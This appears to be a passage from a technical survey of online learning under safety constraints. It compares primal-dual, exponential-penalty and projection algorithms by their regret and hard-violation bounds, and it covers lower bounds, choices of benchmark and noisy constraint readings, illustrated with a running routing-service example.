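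Offsetting remains common in newer work. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study learners that must also estimate the safety threshold, as a self-driving car might on unfamiliar roads. They prove regret and violation bounds of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the violation bound covers only net violation.

### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues stop the swings by regularizing the updates to both the policy and the price. They add a small bonus for randomness in the policy, weighted by τ, which keeps the policy from jumping to extremes. The price loses a fraction ητ of its value in every round, which keeps it from overshooting. Together these changes pull the policy and the price toward a single resting point.

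That resting point is slightly unsafe, because the price stops moving only when the violation added to it equals the amount that damping removes, that is, when g = τλ. If we treat the fast share in the routing example as a probability and set τ = 0.05, the share would settle at about 0.55 instead of 0.5. A smaller τ brings the resting point closer to the limit but weakens the damping, so the learner takes longer to settle.

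By balancing these effects, Müller and colleagues prove that hard violation over K episodes is at most of order K^0.93. This was the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, but the share of bad episodes it allows shrinks extremely slowly as K grows. Ignoring constants, K must reach about 10^42 before the bound ensures that at most 1% of episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, so it gives no meaningful guarantee about a real run.

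Their simulations are more encouraging. In a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the plain primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit to the end of the run. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster without making the swings smaller. The regularized version settled down. The plain algorithm had better net totals, so a comparison on net violation would have favoured the less safe learner. The simulations used settings chosen by experiment, because those in the theorem were so cautious that any benefit took many episodes to appear.

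### Guarantees for the latest policy

Even with a bound on hard violation, bad episodes can occur at any time, so the current one may be bad. A last-iterate guarantee means that, after enough episodes, the latest policy is close to the best safe policy and breaks the limit by little or nothing. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) lists three algorithms that bound hard violation at order √T but have no last-iterate guarantee. Earlier algorithms with such a guarantee had hard violation of order T^(6/7) or worse.

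Their own algorithm, FlexDOME, combines damping with a safety margin that shrinks as the learner gains experience. Mahdavi and colleagues had used a margin too, but theirs only had to cover the total violation by the end of the run. Without offsetting, the margin must cover the error in each episode separately. The proof bounds an episode's violation by

[distance from the resting point + shift caused by damping − margin]_+.

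Zuo and colleagues shrink the margin at the rate t^(−1/6), which is no faster than the errors shrink. Once the margin exceeds the sum of the two errors, the violation is exactly zero, so hard violation over the whole run stays constant up to logarithmic factors. But the margin reduces reward in every episode, so regret rises to order T^(5/6), or 100,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

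The "constant" in the violation bound can be very large. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an opening phase, whose length grows at least like H^9, where H is the number of steps per episode. With five steps, H^9 is about two million. The algorithm also takes the Slater margin as an input, because it uses the margin to cap the price. The operator doesn't need to know a safe policy, but must know how much slack the best one has. In the experiments, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while competing algorithms oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the theoretical margin by 10^(−5) to avoid excessive caution, so the result supports the algorithm's design more than the theorem's constants.

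These results apply to problems with few enough states to list in a table. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, extend them to very large state spaces, provided that a manageable set of features describes the states and actions well enough. Their algorithm outputs a single policy, without needing to store or average earlier ones. For small problems, they also cut the number of episodes needed to bring the latest policy within ε of its target from order ε^(−14) to order ε^(−6). At ε = 0.1, this reduces the number from 10^14 to 10^6, ignoring constants and logarithms. The analysis still assumes Slater's condition. In large problems, it also needs a policy class that can closely approximate each ideal update, and running the algorithm for longer does not remove the error from a poor approximation.

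All three last-iterate results assume that the rewards, the limits and the effects of actions follow fixed probabilities, so the latest policy can approach a fixed target. When users and surroundings change, the target moves, and a policy that had settled safely may have to oscillate again to find the new limit.

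## Limits that an adversary can change

A limit can also change without following fixed probabilities. A regulator may tighten a cap, a supplier may cut capacity, or a competitor may react to what the learner did last week. The theory covers these cases by letting an adversary choose both the loss and the limit after seeing the action, so some violations are unavoidable. The aim is to keep both regret and hard violation small.

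The benchmark x* is the best fixed action that meets the limit in every round, since no learner can match an action that meets the limits only on average. Aggarwal calls the assumption that some fixed action meets the limit in every round "common feasibility". This assumption is weaker than Slater's condition because it requires no margin. It also covers limits of the form max(0, g), which leave no margin because they are never negative.

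According to Sinha and Vaze, the best earlier bounds without Slater's condition came from a 2022 algorithm by Guo and colleagues, with regret of order √T and hard violation of order T^(3/4). That algorithm solves a full optimization problem in every round. Two newer mechanisms have lower violation bounds. One makes the penalty for violation grow exponentially, and the other keeps the learner within every limit revealed so far.

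### A price that grows exponentially

Sinha and Vaze first divide the loss and the limit by 2GD, where G is the steepest slope of either and D is the diameter of the action set. They then replace the limit by its positive part, so that safe rounds earn no credit. With f_t and g_t now standing for these rescaled functions, the algorithm keeps a running total of violation and converts it into a price:

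Q_t = Q_{t−1} + g_t(x_t),

p_t = c·e^(cQ_t), with c = 1/(2√T).

It combines the loss and the limit into a surrogate loss,

h_t(x) = f_t(x) + p_t g_t(x),

takes a gradient step on h_t and projects the result back onto the action set. The step size is D divided by the square root of twice the sum of all squared surrogate slopes so far. This rule, known as AdaGrad, shortens the steps when a high price makes the slopes steep. Unlike the price in primal-dual methods, p_t never falls, because Q_t never falls.

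The proof starts from the shape of the exponential curve. The curve bends upward, so its rise over one round is at most its final slope times the increase in Q:

e^(cQ_t) − e^(cQ_{t−1}) ≤ p_t g_t(x_t).

Now add the round's regret, f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*), to both sides. The benchmark meets every limit, so g_t(x*) = 0, and the right-hand side becomes h_t(x_t) − h_t(x*), which is the round's regret on the surrogate loss. Adding up the rounds gives

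e^(cQ_t) − 1 + regret ≤ surrogate regret.

So a bound on the surrogate regret limits the penalty and the ordinary regret together. AdaGrad keeps the surrogate regret below √t + p_t√t, where the second term reflects the steeper slopes that the price creates. Since c is at most 1/(2√t), the term p_t√t is at most half of e^(cQ_t). Moving it to the left-hand side leaves

regret + ½e^(cQ_t) ≤ √t + 1.

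The exponential is positive, so regret is at most √t + 1, or 2GD(√t + 1) in the original units. A learner that breaks the limit can have negative regret, but the rescaled regret cannot fall below −t/2, so e^(cQ_t) is at most t + 2√t + 2. Taking logarithms gives a bound of order √T log T on hard violation. Mahdavi and colleagues got a weaker bound because their inequality had a square in place of this exponential.

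Sinha and Vaze's results for strongly convex losses also suggest that the large violation bound comes from violations that lower the learner's loss. Regret falls to order log T for such losses, but the violation bound improves to order log T only if we also assume that regret is not negative.

### How long the price takes to work

The price must exceed 1 to pull the routing service's fast share back below its cap. For 10,000 rounds, the formula sets c at 0.005, so the price starts at 0.005. The share reaches 1 in round 3 and stays there while the price rises by about an eighth of a percent per round. The price passes 1 only around round 4,240, and the share takes about 260 more rounds to fall to the cap. By the end of the run, hard violation is about 2,200, roughly half of what the theorem allows.

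The cap in this example is fixed, and the learner has seen it since the first round. In general, the service's violation must reach 4√T·ln(2√T) before the price exceeds 1, so no better proof could remove the logarithm for this algorithm. Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, also constructed a one-dimensional case in which the algorithm's violation is of order √T log T.

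*Optimal Bounds for Adversarial Constrained Online Convex Optimization* reports an algorithm whose regret and violation are both of order √T. The algorithm's surrogate loss enforces a minimum penalty on the constraint, which presumably avoids much of this slow start.

### Running without a planned end

The constant c depends on T because the proof requires c√t to be at most ½ throughout the run. If the operator extends the run past four times its planned length, c√t exceeds 1 and the proof no longer bounds the violation.

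Sarkar and Sinha let c shrink over time, roughly like 1/√t with some logarithmic factors. That creates a new difficulty. With a smaller c, the same total violation produces a smaller penalty, whereas the proof needs the penalty never to fall. They therefore inflate the total as c shrinks:

Q_t = (c_{t−1}/c_t)·Q_{t−1} + g_t(x_t).

The product c_t Q_t now never decreases. A violation from round 100 is counted about 2.4 times in Q_t by round 400, so Q_t overstates the total violation, and any upper bound on Q_t also bounds that total. The logarithmic factors in c_t keep the sum of its squares below ¼ however long the run lasts. With these two changes, the earlier argument works after every round t and gives both regret of order √t and the violation bound at every stopping time.

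The method of Yu and colleagues does not need T either. With a small modification, it extends to adversarial limits, where its regret is of order √T and its hard violation is of order √T log T.

### Buying less violation with more regret

An operator may accept more regret in exchange for fewer violations. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give an algorithm with a setting β between 0 and 1. For actions with d coordinates over T rounds, and ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order √(dT) + T^β and its hard violation is of order dT^(1−β). With d = 1 and a million rounds, these orders are about 2,000 for regret and 1,000 for violation at β = 1/2, and about 33,000 and 32 at β = 3/4.

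The general algorithm covers the action set with a fine grid and treats each grid point as an expert. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) estimates that this takes on the order of T^d operations per round, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of coordinates in an action. With two coordinates and 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 million operations before every action. Sinha and Vaze have efficient versions for two narrower cases. In one, the learner spreads its choice over a finite list of options, and the losses and limits are linear. In the other, the functions are smooth, meaning that their slopes change gradually.

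### Projecting onto every limit seen so far

The second mechanism, from Vaze and Sinha, has no price. Let S_t be the set of actions that meet all the limits revealed through round t. Each new limit can only remove actions from this set, so the sets are nested, with S_t inside S_{t−1}. The learner takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then moves to the nearest point of the current set:

x_{t+1} = the nearest point of S_t to x_t − η_t∇f_t(x_t), with η_t = D/(G√t).

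The usual proof for gradient descent still gives regret of order √T, because x* belongs to every S_t.

The action x_t lies in S_{t−1}, so it meets every limit revealed before round t. It can break only the new one, and by at most G times its distance from S_t. Therefore

hard violation ≤ G × (the sum of the distances from x_t to S_t).

Violations stop if the limits stop changing. The routing service starts at a share of 0, learns the cap in round 1 and never exceeds it. If it started at a share of 1, its hard violation over the whole run would be 0.5, compared with about 2,200 for the exponential price.

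The remaining question is how far a shrinking set can push the learner in total. With a single coordinate, S_t is an interval. A cut that pushes the learner a distance p shortens the interval by at least p, and the interval can shrink by at most D in total. Total violation is therefore at most GD for any number of rounds. If the sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, the same argument works for each coordinate separately. For nested balls, a push of length p requires the diameter to shrink by at least p, so total violation is again at most GD.

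Other sets can lose much less width or perimeter than the distance the learner is pushed. For example, a cut across the flat top of a wide set can move the learner down by p while barely changing either measure. Vaze and Sinha's violation bound therefore depends on V, which is computed from the sets' shapes and the distances between them. If V grows too large, their method switches to the exponential penalty, which keeps the worst-case violation at order √T log T.

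### Two coordinates: order T^(1/3)

Researchers widely believed that, with two or more coordinates, a learner with regret of order √T could not keep its worst-case violation below order √T. In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues refuted this for two coordinates, using the projection algorithm unchanged. In their proof, they measure both the area and the perimeter of the permitted set.

Suppose a new limit pushes the learner a distance p, and let w be the width of the old set along the cutting line. The cut removes at least a triangle with height p and base w, so the area falls by at least pw/2. The perimeter falls by at least

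√(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

If w is small, the set has a narrow tip, and the perimeter falls by almost p. If w is large, the perimeter hardly changes, but the area falls substantially. At the worst intermediate width, one of the two losses, after scaling the area by 2/D, is still at least p^(3/2)/√(2D). The initial set has limited area and perimeter, so the sum of p^(3/2) over all rounds is bounded by a constant times D^(3/2). The adversary can do the most damage by spreading this allowance evenly over the run, with pushes of about D·T^(−2/3) in each round. They add up to order T^(1/3), and the full bound is

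hard violation ≤ 4GD·T^(1/3).

With G = D = 1 and a million rounds, the bound on total violation is 400, compared with 60,800 for the exponential penalty. At most 4,000 rounds, or 0.4% of the run, can then exceed their limit by 0.1 or more. Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the true violation with two coordinates does not grow with the number of rounds. Their method does not extend directly to three or more coordinates, where the obvious measures of volume and surface give bounds worse than √T.

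### More coordinates: order √T

In May 2026, Sarkar and Sinha's *Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction* proved that the projection algorithm keeps both regret and violation at order √T for any fixed number of coordinates, which removes the logarithm in the exponential-penalty bound. For strongly convex losses, both are of order log T.

The proof uses the theory of self-contracted paths. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020) defines a path as self-contracted if, for any three points in order along it, the second is at least as close to the third as the first is. The length of such a path inside a bounded region is at most the region's diameter times a constant that depends only on the number of coordinates.

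Repeated projection onto nested sets produces a self-contracted path, because each projection never takes the learner farther from any point in the smaller set, which contains all its later positions. If every loss were flat, total violation would therefore stay bounded as T grows. Gradient steps interrupt this contraction. The step in round t has length at most D/√t, so the steps add up to at most about 2D√T, the same order as the violation bound.

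A guarantee that holds "for any fixed number of coordinates" can include a very large constant that depends on that number. In *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026) describe the constant in the earlier analysis as of order d^(d/2), where d is the number of coordinates. They replace it with a factor of order √(d log(1+d)). For ten coordinates, ignoring constant multipliers, the first is 100,000 and the second is about 5.

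The algorithm uses a "chaser", a rule that picks a point in each new set while moving not much further than a path planned with all the sets known in advance. The learner accepts the chaser's point if that point keeps the total loss low enough. Otherwise, the learner jumps to the action in S_t that minimizes the total loss so far plus a quadratic term, and starts a new chaser there. It plays the chosen point z_t one round later, when a new limit may have made it unsafe. The next point, z_{t+1}, meets that new limit, so the violation in that round is at most G times the distance from z_t to z_{t+1}. The total violation is therefore at most G times the total distance moved.

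This method reduces the dependence on the number of coordinates but requires more computation, because in every round it must run the chaser and find the exact minimizer of an accumulated loss over S_t. Sarkar and Chakrabartty leave open whether an algorithm that uses only projections and gradients can match its dependence on d.

### A lower bound for the projection algorithm

The conjecture of constant violation lasted until July 2026. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, built a sequence of losses and limits on which the projection algorithm's violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)). (The abstract prints the symbol for an upper bound, but the theorem proves a lower bound.)

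The construction resembles peeling an onion one small patch at a time:

1. The permitted set starts as a ball. Inside it, the adversary draws about T^(1/d) concentric spheres, evenly spaced, with the smallest at half the original radius.
2. On each sphere it marks about T^((d−1)/(2d)) points. The learner starts at the first point on the outermost sphere.
3. The adversary reveals a flat cut that touches the next sphere directly beneath the learner. The cut removes a small cap around the learner's position, and the action just played breaks the new limit by order T^(−1/d).
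4. Projection moves the learner down to the cut. The adversary then uses sloping losses to draw it to the next marked point, which is still permitted because the cap was too narrow to include it.
5. The adversary repeats the last two steps for every point on the sphere, then continues on the next sphere.

There are about T^((d+1)/(2d)) cuts, and multiplying this number by the violation at each cut gives the stated total. The adversary cannot simply mark more points, because the learner's gradient steps shrink to about 1/√T and the learner needs time to move between points.

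For two coordinates and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the adversary uses 100 circles with 10 points on each and makes 1,000 cuts, one every ten rounds. If G and the ball's radius are both 1, each cut causes a violation of 0.005, for a total of 5. The total is small, but it grows like T^(1/4), so the conjecture is false for this algorithm.

The table gives the orders for the projection algorithm, with the values for a million rounds, before constants:

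| Coordinates | Proved upper bound | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant |
| 2 | T^(1/3): 100 | T^(1/4): 32 |
| 3 | T^(1/2): 1,000 | T^(1/3): 100 |
| 10 | T^(1/2): 1,000 | T^(9/20): 501 |

The lower bound applies to this algorithm, but not to every algorithm. The adversary knows the step sizes, so it can calculate exactly where the learner will be and place the next cut there. A learner with different steps would end up elsewhere, so the construction would not show that its violation must grow.

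The best simultaneous lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite for all algorithms is of order √T for regret and √d for violation, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of coordinates. Sinha and Vaze relied on this √d bound when they called their 2024 violation bound optimal up to a logarithm, but √d reaches √T only if d is comparable to T. With two coordinates, the lower bound leaves open whether some other algorithm could keep regret at order √T and violation constant.

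### Choosing between the two

| | Exponential price | Projection onto all past limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | at most 2GD(√t + 1) | order √T |
| Hard violation | at most 4GD·ln(2(1 + 2T))·√T | GD for one coordinate; 4GD·T^(1/3) for two; order √T for any fixed number |
| Limits already revealed | the learner may keep breaking them | the learner never breaks them again |
| Information after each round | the value and slope of g_t at the chosen action | the whole set of actions that g_t permits |
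| Computation per round | two slopes and a projection onto a fixed set | one slope and a projection onto S_t, which may grow complicated |
| Memory | the current action and two running sums | every past limit that still affects S_t |
| Constants needed in advance | G, D and T; the later version does not need T | G and D |
| Assumptions | convex functions, bounded slopes, common feasibility | the same |

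The projection algorithm has the stronger guarantee when actions have few coordinates and the operator can store and process the limits. In the onion construction, S_t may have up to 1,000 edges after 10,000 rounds, and projecting onto such a set requires the kind of computation that Mahdavi and colleagues set out to avoid. The exponential penalty suits a learner with many coordinates or limited computing power, though the constants in its guarantee allow thousands of unsafe rounds.

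Errors in the limits also affect the two algorithms differently. If a faulty sensor once reports a cap of 0.1 when the true cap is 0.5, the exponential price rises slightly, and the learner may recover in later rounds. The projection algorithm adds the false cap to S_t permanently, so the share never exceeds 0.1 again. A reading that is too high would let the learner break the true cap until a correct reading arrived. Both theorems assume exact information, and Aggarwal shows that persistent noise in the readings rules out guarantees this strong on hard violation.

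### When rules conflict

Common feasibility requires one fixed action to satisfy every rule that will ever apply. Suppose a safety rule caps the routing service's fast share at 0.4 in some rounds, and a delivery-time rule requires at least 0.6 in others, so no share meets both. An adversary that sees the chosen share can apply the cap whenever the share is 0.5 or more, and the minimum whenever it is below 0.5. Every round then breaks a rule by at least 0.1, so hard violation is at least 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, whatever learning algorithm the service uses.

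Such a conflict between rules is immediately visible with the projection algorithm, because S_t becomes empty and there is no point to project onto. The operator must then decide which rule to relax. The exponential-price algorithm keeps running without an error message, but its proof no longer applies because no benchmark satisfies g_t(x*) = 0 in every round.

Rules can also be compatible but leave almost no actions that could serve as the benchmark. Suppose the cap is 0.5 in every round except one, when maintenance requires a share of 0. The only action that meets every limit is 0, so the benchmark's total loss is 0. A service that used the fast route whenever the rules allowed could save almost 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, but a regret bound against this benchmark does not guarantee any of that saving. Yu and colleagues call this kind of benchmark "rather restrictive". After the maintenance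 round, the projection algorithm keeps the share at 0 for the rest of the run, so it gives up all later savings.

If an operator deleted the maintenance limit from S_t once it expired, the sets would no longer be nested, and the argument that they can lose only a limited length or area would fail. If the cap kept alternating between 0.5 and 0, a learner that returned to 0.5 each time the cap rose could add 0.5 to its hard violation in every cycle.

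*Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Supantha and Sinha, 2026) drops the assumption of a common feasible action and compares the learner with a benchmark that may change from round to round. One of its algorithms projects onto the constraint sets and achieves the best possible order of regret. The other avoids these projections and has better violation bounds when conditions change quickly. With either algorithm, the conflict between the cap and the delivery rule still adds at least 0.1 to the violation in every round. Without a common feasible action, a violation bound can be small only for sequences of limits in which such conflicts are rare or absent.

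## What no learner can promise

Two further results rule out guarantees even when some fixed action meets the limit in every round. First, if the limit can change arbitrarily, no learner can both balance its own total and match the best action that only has to balance over the whole run. Second, if the readings of the limit are noisy, no learner can be sure of keeping both regret and hard violation small. Both results apply to every learning rule, so reading the code does not help an auditor here.

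### A grant that may never come

Suppose the routing service starts with no allowance, uses one unit for each unit of unchecked work, and only has to balance its account by the end of the run. In each of the first T/2 rounds, the loss is −x and the limit value is g(x) = x, where x is the amount of unchecked work. After that, the loss is zero whatever the service does, and the regulator either grants one unit of allowance per round (g = −1) or grants nothing (g = 0).

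Let S be the sum of the service's shares in the first phase.

- If the grant comes, a fixed share of 1 uses T/2 units and gets T/2 units back. It balances, so it is the benchmark, with a total loss of −T/2. The service's total loss is −S, so its regret is T/2 − S.
- If the grant does not come, the service never recovers the S units it used, so its net violation is S.

The service chooses its first-phase actions before it learns what the regulator decides, so S is the same in both cases. The regret in one case and the violation in the other add up to T/2, so at least one of them must be T/4 or more. Over 10,000 rounds, that is at least 2,500. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the same sum holds for the average value of S. Knowing in advance when the regulator will decide and what the two options are doesn't help either. A steady share of one half gives exactly T/4 in both cases, so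 T/4 is the best guarantee any learner can achieve here.

Mannor and colleagues proved the original theorem with a repeated game in which the opponent reacts to the learner. In each round, the learner picks a row and the opponent picks a column. The learner's average penalty must end at or below zero.

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
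| Bottom row | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The opponent plays right until the learner's use of the top row has fallen to three quarters of all rounds so far. It then plays left for the same number of rounds and starts again. The learner cannot stay above three quarters forever, because against an opponent who always plays right, it can meet the limit only by using the top row at most half the time.

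At the end of each cycle the opponent has played both columns equally often, so always choosing the top row would have earned 1 per round with an average penalty of zero. The learner has earned at most 7/8 per round, because it used the top row in at most three quarters of the rounds before the opponent's last switch, and those rounds make up at least half the run. This gap of at least 1/8 per round returns in every cycle. In *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016) carried the argument over to online convex optimization, showing that the regret of any learner that meets the limit on average keeps returning to at least about t/8 after t rounds.

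Mannor and colleagues also found that if the opponent in this game plays right in a fraction q of the rounds, the learner can guarantee a reward of 1 − q per round, but no more. At q = 1/2, that is half of what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned.

The difficulty disappears when the opponent cannot influence the penalty, as with a fixed limit. A fixed action then meets the limit over the whole run only if it meets it in every round, and the opponent cannot offset earlier overspending by loosening the limit later. This is why algorithms for fixed limits, such as Yu and Neely's, can keep both regret and net violation low.

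### A strict budget moves the problem into regret

An operator could try to avoid the theorem's limits by stopping the learner as soon as its budget runs out. This keeps the violation at zero, but the learner still faces much the same gamble. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Immorlica and colleagues known as the "spend or save" dilemma.

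The learner has a budget of T/2 units and can spend one unit or nothing in each round. In the first half of the run, each unit spent earns 1/2. In the second half, each unit earns either 1 throughout or 0 throughout. If the second half earns 0, the best fixed plan is to spend one unit every round until the budget runs out, which earns T/4. If it earns 1, the best fixed plan is to spend with probability 1/2 in every round, which earns 3T/8.

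A learner that spends s units in the first half has regret of at least T/4 − s/2 if the second half is worthless, and at least s/2 − T/8 if it is valuable. These two bounds add up to T/8, so one of them is at least T/16, or 625 over 10,000 rounds. An auditor could certify that this learner stays within its budget, since a few lines of code can enforce that, but nobody could certify that it will spend the budget nearly as well as the best fixed plan.

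### The three benchmarks in use

Later work avoids the theorem by placing stricter requirements on the benchmark. The table compares the three common choices of benchmark, using an example in which the cap on the fast share is 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round.

| The benchmark must meet the limit | Benchmark share in the example | What a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| in total: Σ g_t(x*) ≤ 0 | about 0.5 | if limits change arbitrarily, regret and violation cannot both grow more slowly than T |
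| in expectation: E[g_t(x*)] ≤ 0 | 0.5 | if limits are independent draws from one distribution, regret of order √T and net violation of order √T log T |
| in every round: g_t(x*) ≤ 0 for all t | 0 | even against an adversary, regret of order √T and hard violation of order √T log T or better |

The theorem does not apply to the expectation benchmark because, when draws are independent, the first half of a run gives information about the second. In the grant example, the first half gives no information about what the regulator will do.

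But a learner that matches this benchmark may still break the limit often. At a share of 0.5, the service exceeds its cap by 0.5 in every round with a cap of 0. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected hard violation is 2,500, although its expected net violation is zero. So no learner can guarantee both low regret against this benchmark and low hard violation.

The every-round benchmark allows a bound on hard violation, but a learner with low regret against it can still miss large savings, as in the maintenance example. In the grant example, the benchmark permits only a share of 0, so a service that always plays 0 has no regret even if the grant comes. Yu and colleagues stress that guarantees against the every-round benchmark do not carry over to the expectation benchmark, even though an adversary could have chosen any sequence of limits that arises at random.

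Operators may well want a certificate that the learner meets its limits on average over the year and performs nearly as well as the best fixed policy that also meets them on average. An auditor should refuse to issue this certificate if the limits can change arbitrarily. The auditor can certify low regret against the best fixed policy that meets the limits in every round, but the certificate should state that benchmark, because the operator may otherwise read it as the stronger claim.

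### Between the total and the single round

Some researchers have looked for benchmarks less restrictive than the every-round one that a learner can still compete with. Braverman and colleagues report a 2019 result by Liakopoulos and colleagues, whose benchmark must satisfy the constraint on average over every window of K consecutive rounds. Regret and net violation are then both of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this bound is 10,000 when K is 1 and 100,000 when K is 1,000. As K approaches T, the bound approaches T, which is consistent with Mannor's theorem.

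In *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix a spending schedule for a learner with a strict budget and measure how far a candidate strategy's cumulative spending strays from it. If D is the largest gap and F is the number of candidate strategies, they achieve regret of order (D + √T)·√(log F), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the schedule is half a unit per round, a strategy that spends one unit every second round is never more than half a unit off, so it adds little to the bound. The spend-everything-first strategy in the dilemma gets T/4 ahead of the schedule, so the bound grows in proportion to T. The result assumes that an action's reward is at most a constant multiple of the budget it uses.

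A learner can also keep the in-total benchmark and aim for only part of its reward. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, guarantee a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of it, with violation that grows more slowly than T. Here ρ is the margin by which some strategy satisfies the limits in every round. With a margin of 0.5 the learner is guaranteed a third of the benchmark's reward, and with a margin of 0.1 only an eleventh. In the example with the grant, the margin is zero, and so is the guaranteed fraction. This is correct, because a service that keeps its violation low in case the grant fails must forgo nearly all the savings.

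### A noisy meter or a moving cap

So far the learner has known exactly how far each action broke the limit. Aggarwal studies what happens when the learner sees this value only with an error that averages zero. The slope of g doesn't make up for the missing information, because adding a constant to g changes which actions the limit permits but not its slope.

The central example is the routing service itself, with loss −x. Let θ be 0.1 and consider two possible worlds:

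- The cap is always 0.5, and the meter has an error of +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability.
- The meter is exact, and the cap is 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability.

Whether the meter is noisy or the cap moves, the reading is x − 0.5 plus or minus 0.1, with a fresh coin toss deciding the sign. The readings therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and so do the actions of any learner that relies on them. But the service can lawfully run at 0.5 if the meter is noisy, while only shares up to 0.4 are lawful in every round if the cap moves.

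Write y for x − 0.5. With the noisy meter, a round adds −y to the regret against 0.5. With the moving cap, it adds an expected hard violation of

V(y) = ½[y − θ]_+ + ½[y + θ]_+.

These two quantities satisfy

−y + 2V(y) = max{θ, |y|} ≥ θ.

We can check this in three cases. If y is below −θ, both positive parts are zero and the left side is −y, which exceeds θ. If y lies between −θ and θ, only the second positive part is nonzero, and the left side is −y + y + θ = θ. If y is above θ, the two positive parts sum to 2y, and the left side is −y + 2y = y.

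Over all rounds, the regret with the noisy meter plus twice the hard violation with the moving cap is at least θT. So either the regret or the violation must be at least θT/3, which is 333 over 10,000 rounds. A constant share of about 0.467 gives 333 for both, so the bound is exact. With errors of 0.5 either way, the bound rises to T/6.

With exact readings, a learner can keep both quantities at order √T in this problem. A learner without exact readings does much worse because it cannot tell whether the variation comes from the meter or from the cap. The cap need not be random. The hard violation is an average over coin tosses, so for each learner some fixed sequence of caps produces a hard violation at least as large as that average.

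### When the learner knows the noise

The two worlds are indistinguishable only because the meter's error may differ between them. If the meter were known to be exact, a learner would soon detect that the cap sometimes drops to 0.4 and would stay at 0.4.

Aggarwal therefore also considers errors that follow a known bell curve with standard deviation σ. The learner can now tell the worlds apart eventually, but it may take extremely long. Hard violation depends on the strictest cap that ever occurs, whereas noisy readings mostly reveal averages. Two random caps can have different extremes and still agree on their mean, their variance and many further moments, and the noise blurs what is left. Aggarwal constructs such pairs and proves that the larger of regret and hard violation is at least of order

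min{σ, 1} · T · (log log T / log T)².

This rules out keeping both at order T^0.99, or T to any other power below 1, but it doesn't rule out every rate slower than T.

The constants make the result much milder for runs of ordinary length. With σ = 1, the explicit bound is only about 220 for a million rounds, and it doesn't exceed √T until about 38 million rounds. When the noise is unknown, the bound for a million rounds is about 167,000. A certifier would gain a good deal from knowing how the meter behaves, although this theorem doesn't show that any algorithm achieves low hard violation with that knowledge.

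### Why window violation is still within reach

Errors that average zero largely cancel when the learner adds up signed readings. Over T rounds, the expected error in the largest window sum is at most 4σ√T. Taking the positive part of each reading before adding prevents this cancellation. If the service sits exactly at its limit and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.1, the positive parts average about 0.04. An algorithm that adds them up over 10,000 rounds then records a total violation of about 400, even though no violation occurred.

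Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, therefore keeps a signed balance. It works like the battery shortfall, with noisy readings in place of the true values. In each round the algorithm

1. turns the balance Q_{t−1} from the previous round into a price, w_t = α(e^(αQ_{t−1}) − 1), where α is of order √(log T/T);
2. plays x_t and receives noisy readings of the two slopes and of the limit's value;
3. takes a gradient step on the loss plus w_t times the limit, and projects onto the fixed action set;
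4. cuts the value reading off at ±1/α, which gives m_t, and updates the balance to Q_t = [Q_{t−1} + m_t − r_t]_+, where r_t is a small amount of forgiveness.

Several details of the algorithm are there to handle noise. The algorithm sets the price before the new readings arrive, because otherwise an error in the value could be correlated with an error in the slope and bias the step. The cut-off keeps one extreme reading from making the exponential huge, so the theorem needs a bound only on the variance of the value errors. Noise often pushes a small balance below zero, and each reset then raises it slightly. The price is zero at a zero balance, where the penalty curve is flat, so these resets affect the proof very little.

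The forgiveness r_t has two parts. One is constant and covers the bias from the cut-off and the effect of random jumps on the exponential. The other works as in the algorithm of Yu and colleagues. Here too, forgiven overspending still counts toward the true violation.

The algorithm achieves expected regret of order √T and expected window violation of order √(T log T), against the every-round benchmark and without a Slater margin. It needs T, D, σ and a bound on the slope readings as inputs, though restarting it at doubling intervals removes the need for T. With σ = 0.1, exact slopes and a million rounds, the full bounds for the routing service are about 4,400 for regret and 108,000 for window violation. Forgiveness accounts for more than three quarters of the window bound, and the meter's errors account for 400. Over 10,000 rounds the window bound is about 9,300, which is useless because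 the service cannot exceed its cap by more than 5,000 in total.

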